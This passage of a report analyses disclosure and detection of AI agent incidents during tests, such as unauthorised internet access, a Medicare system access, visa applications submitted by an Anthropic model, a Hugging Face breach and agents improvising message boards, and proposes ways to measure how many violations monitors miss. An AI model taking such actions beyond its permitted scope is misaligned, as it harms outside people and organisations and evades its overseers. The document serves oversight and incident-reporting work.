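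The Medicare delay was longer, and its cause is less clear. OpenAI may have found the access in June and waited almost three months to tell the government, or its monitoring may have missed the access until September, in which case it gave notice promptly. The inbox that staff checked once a day can explain only about a day of the delay. On 28 July, 40 days after the access, OpenAI stated that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face breach. It could have known about the Medicare access by then and considered it less serious, so the statement does not show whether it knew.

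A similar question is when Anthropic noticed its model's visa applications. The model submitted some in May and more in August, and the company disclosed them at least four months after the first. If Anthropic noticed the first applications in May, the later ones would suggest that it failed to learn from them. If it noticed nothing until after August, the main problem was detection. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government. The State Department could see the forms on its website but would have needed some way to recognise that they came from a test.

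OpenAI officials already knew about the case of the German wiki, so better detection would not have helped. OpenAI later pointed out that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS. The company has since filed an incident report with the European Commission. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson would not say when the company filed it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether it met the requirement to report "without undue delay".

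### Whether a warning about Gemini could have helped

Google and Meta models breached outside systems during tests run with Irregular, a contractor that assesses the security risks of AI models. Google's model, Gemini, did so in May. That month, an OpenAI team also saw an agent reach the internet without permission, and Anthropic's model submitted its first visa applications. Each of these May events could have looked like a fault in one company's test, but someone who knew about all three might have recognised a wider problem more than a month before the Hugging Face breach.

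Failed attempts could have given an even earlier warning. Jacob Krell argues in Infosecurity Magazine that near misses will be the most valuable contributions to an exchange such as SAFE. OpenAI had a near miss on 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to reach the internet, 18 days before agents succeeded.

However, a warning can help only if it reaches people in time and they act on it. To know whether sharing the Gemini event would have made a difference, an investigator would need evidence on four points:

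1. **When Google or Irregular understood the event.** If they found it months later in old logs, they had nothing to share in May.
2. **What caused it.** A mistake in Irregular's test environment would have mattered mainly to its other clients. A general tendency of capable agents to look for a way round an impossible task would have mattered to every developer.
3. **Which later tests had the same weakness.** Meta could have benefited only if its breach came after the warning and had a related cause.
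4. **What the recipients would have changed.** Emails, risk assessments and decisions to continue a test would show whether staff lacked information or had it and carried on.

On 27 June, OpenAI staff had direct evidence from their own systems and still allowed the evaluation to continue. A summary of a competitor's incident would have told them less, so it might not have led them to stop the evaluation either. But a report from outside might have reached more senior people and persuaded them that the behaviour was part of a pattern.

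The companies could test this in retrospect. They could write the warning that Google could have sent on a given date and give it, with the information OpenAI had at the time, to security engineers who do not know what happened next. A second group would receive only OpenAI's information. If many more engineers in the first group decided to stop the evaluation, the warning would probably have been useful.

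Irregular worked on both tests, so it may also have been able to spot a common problem even if Google and Meta shared nothing with each other. It could have warned one client about the other's incident only if its contracts allowed it to share anonymised findings.

### The UK institute's report on its own tests

The UK AI Security Institute published its account much faster than most developers did. It tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in July and reported in early August that they had engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Less than six weeks passed between the first test run and publication, whereas it took 84 days for the Australian government to hear about the Medicare access.

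The institute had some advantages. It ran the tests and held the logs, so it did not have to ask another company what had happened. It had no product whose reputation could suffer, though it had to admit that its tests had affected outsiders. It also had only ten runs to review, while OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments involved tens of thousands of agents.

The table omits the dates on which the faster organisation detected the actions and notified the people affected, so its speed does not prove that its monitoring was better. The comparison does show that an organisation can publish useful findings about a serious incident within weeks. Publishing early also alerted other testers to a shared problem. METR and Redwood point out that agents from other companies had improvised message boards too.

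### Why the table cannot give a detection rate

The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually found, so it cannot be used to calculate the detection rate. That would also require the number of incidents that nobody found or disclosed. KQED observes that no one in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have behaved this way at companies that decided not to disclose it.

The table also can't be used to rank developers. OpenAI has the most entries, but it also searched the records of millions of past runs after the July breach. The delays listed are biased towards short ones, because recent incidents that take a long time to discover are still missing. If an agent entered a system on 1 November and the delay matched the one in the Medicare case, the system's owner would not find out until 24 January 2027.

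Developers could estimate what share of violations their monitors miss by planting harmless ones in their own test environments. If an auditor secretly planted 50 and the monitors caught 35, the detection rate for violations of that type would be 70%. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. If it published the results, they could provide such a figure.

Two teams could estimate how many past incidents were missed by searching the same logs independently. Suppose the first team finds 40 incidents, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 60. Together the teams found 50, so both missed about 10. The number missed would be higher if some incidents were so well hidden that neither team was likely to find them.
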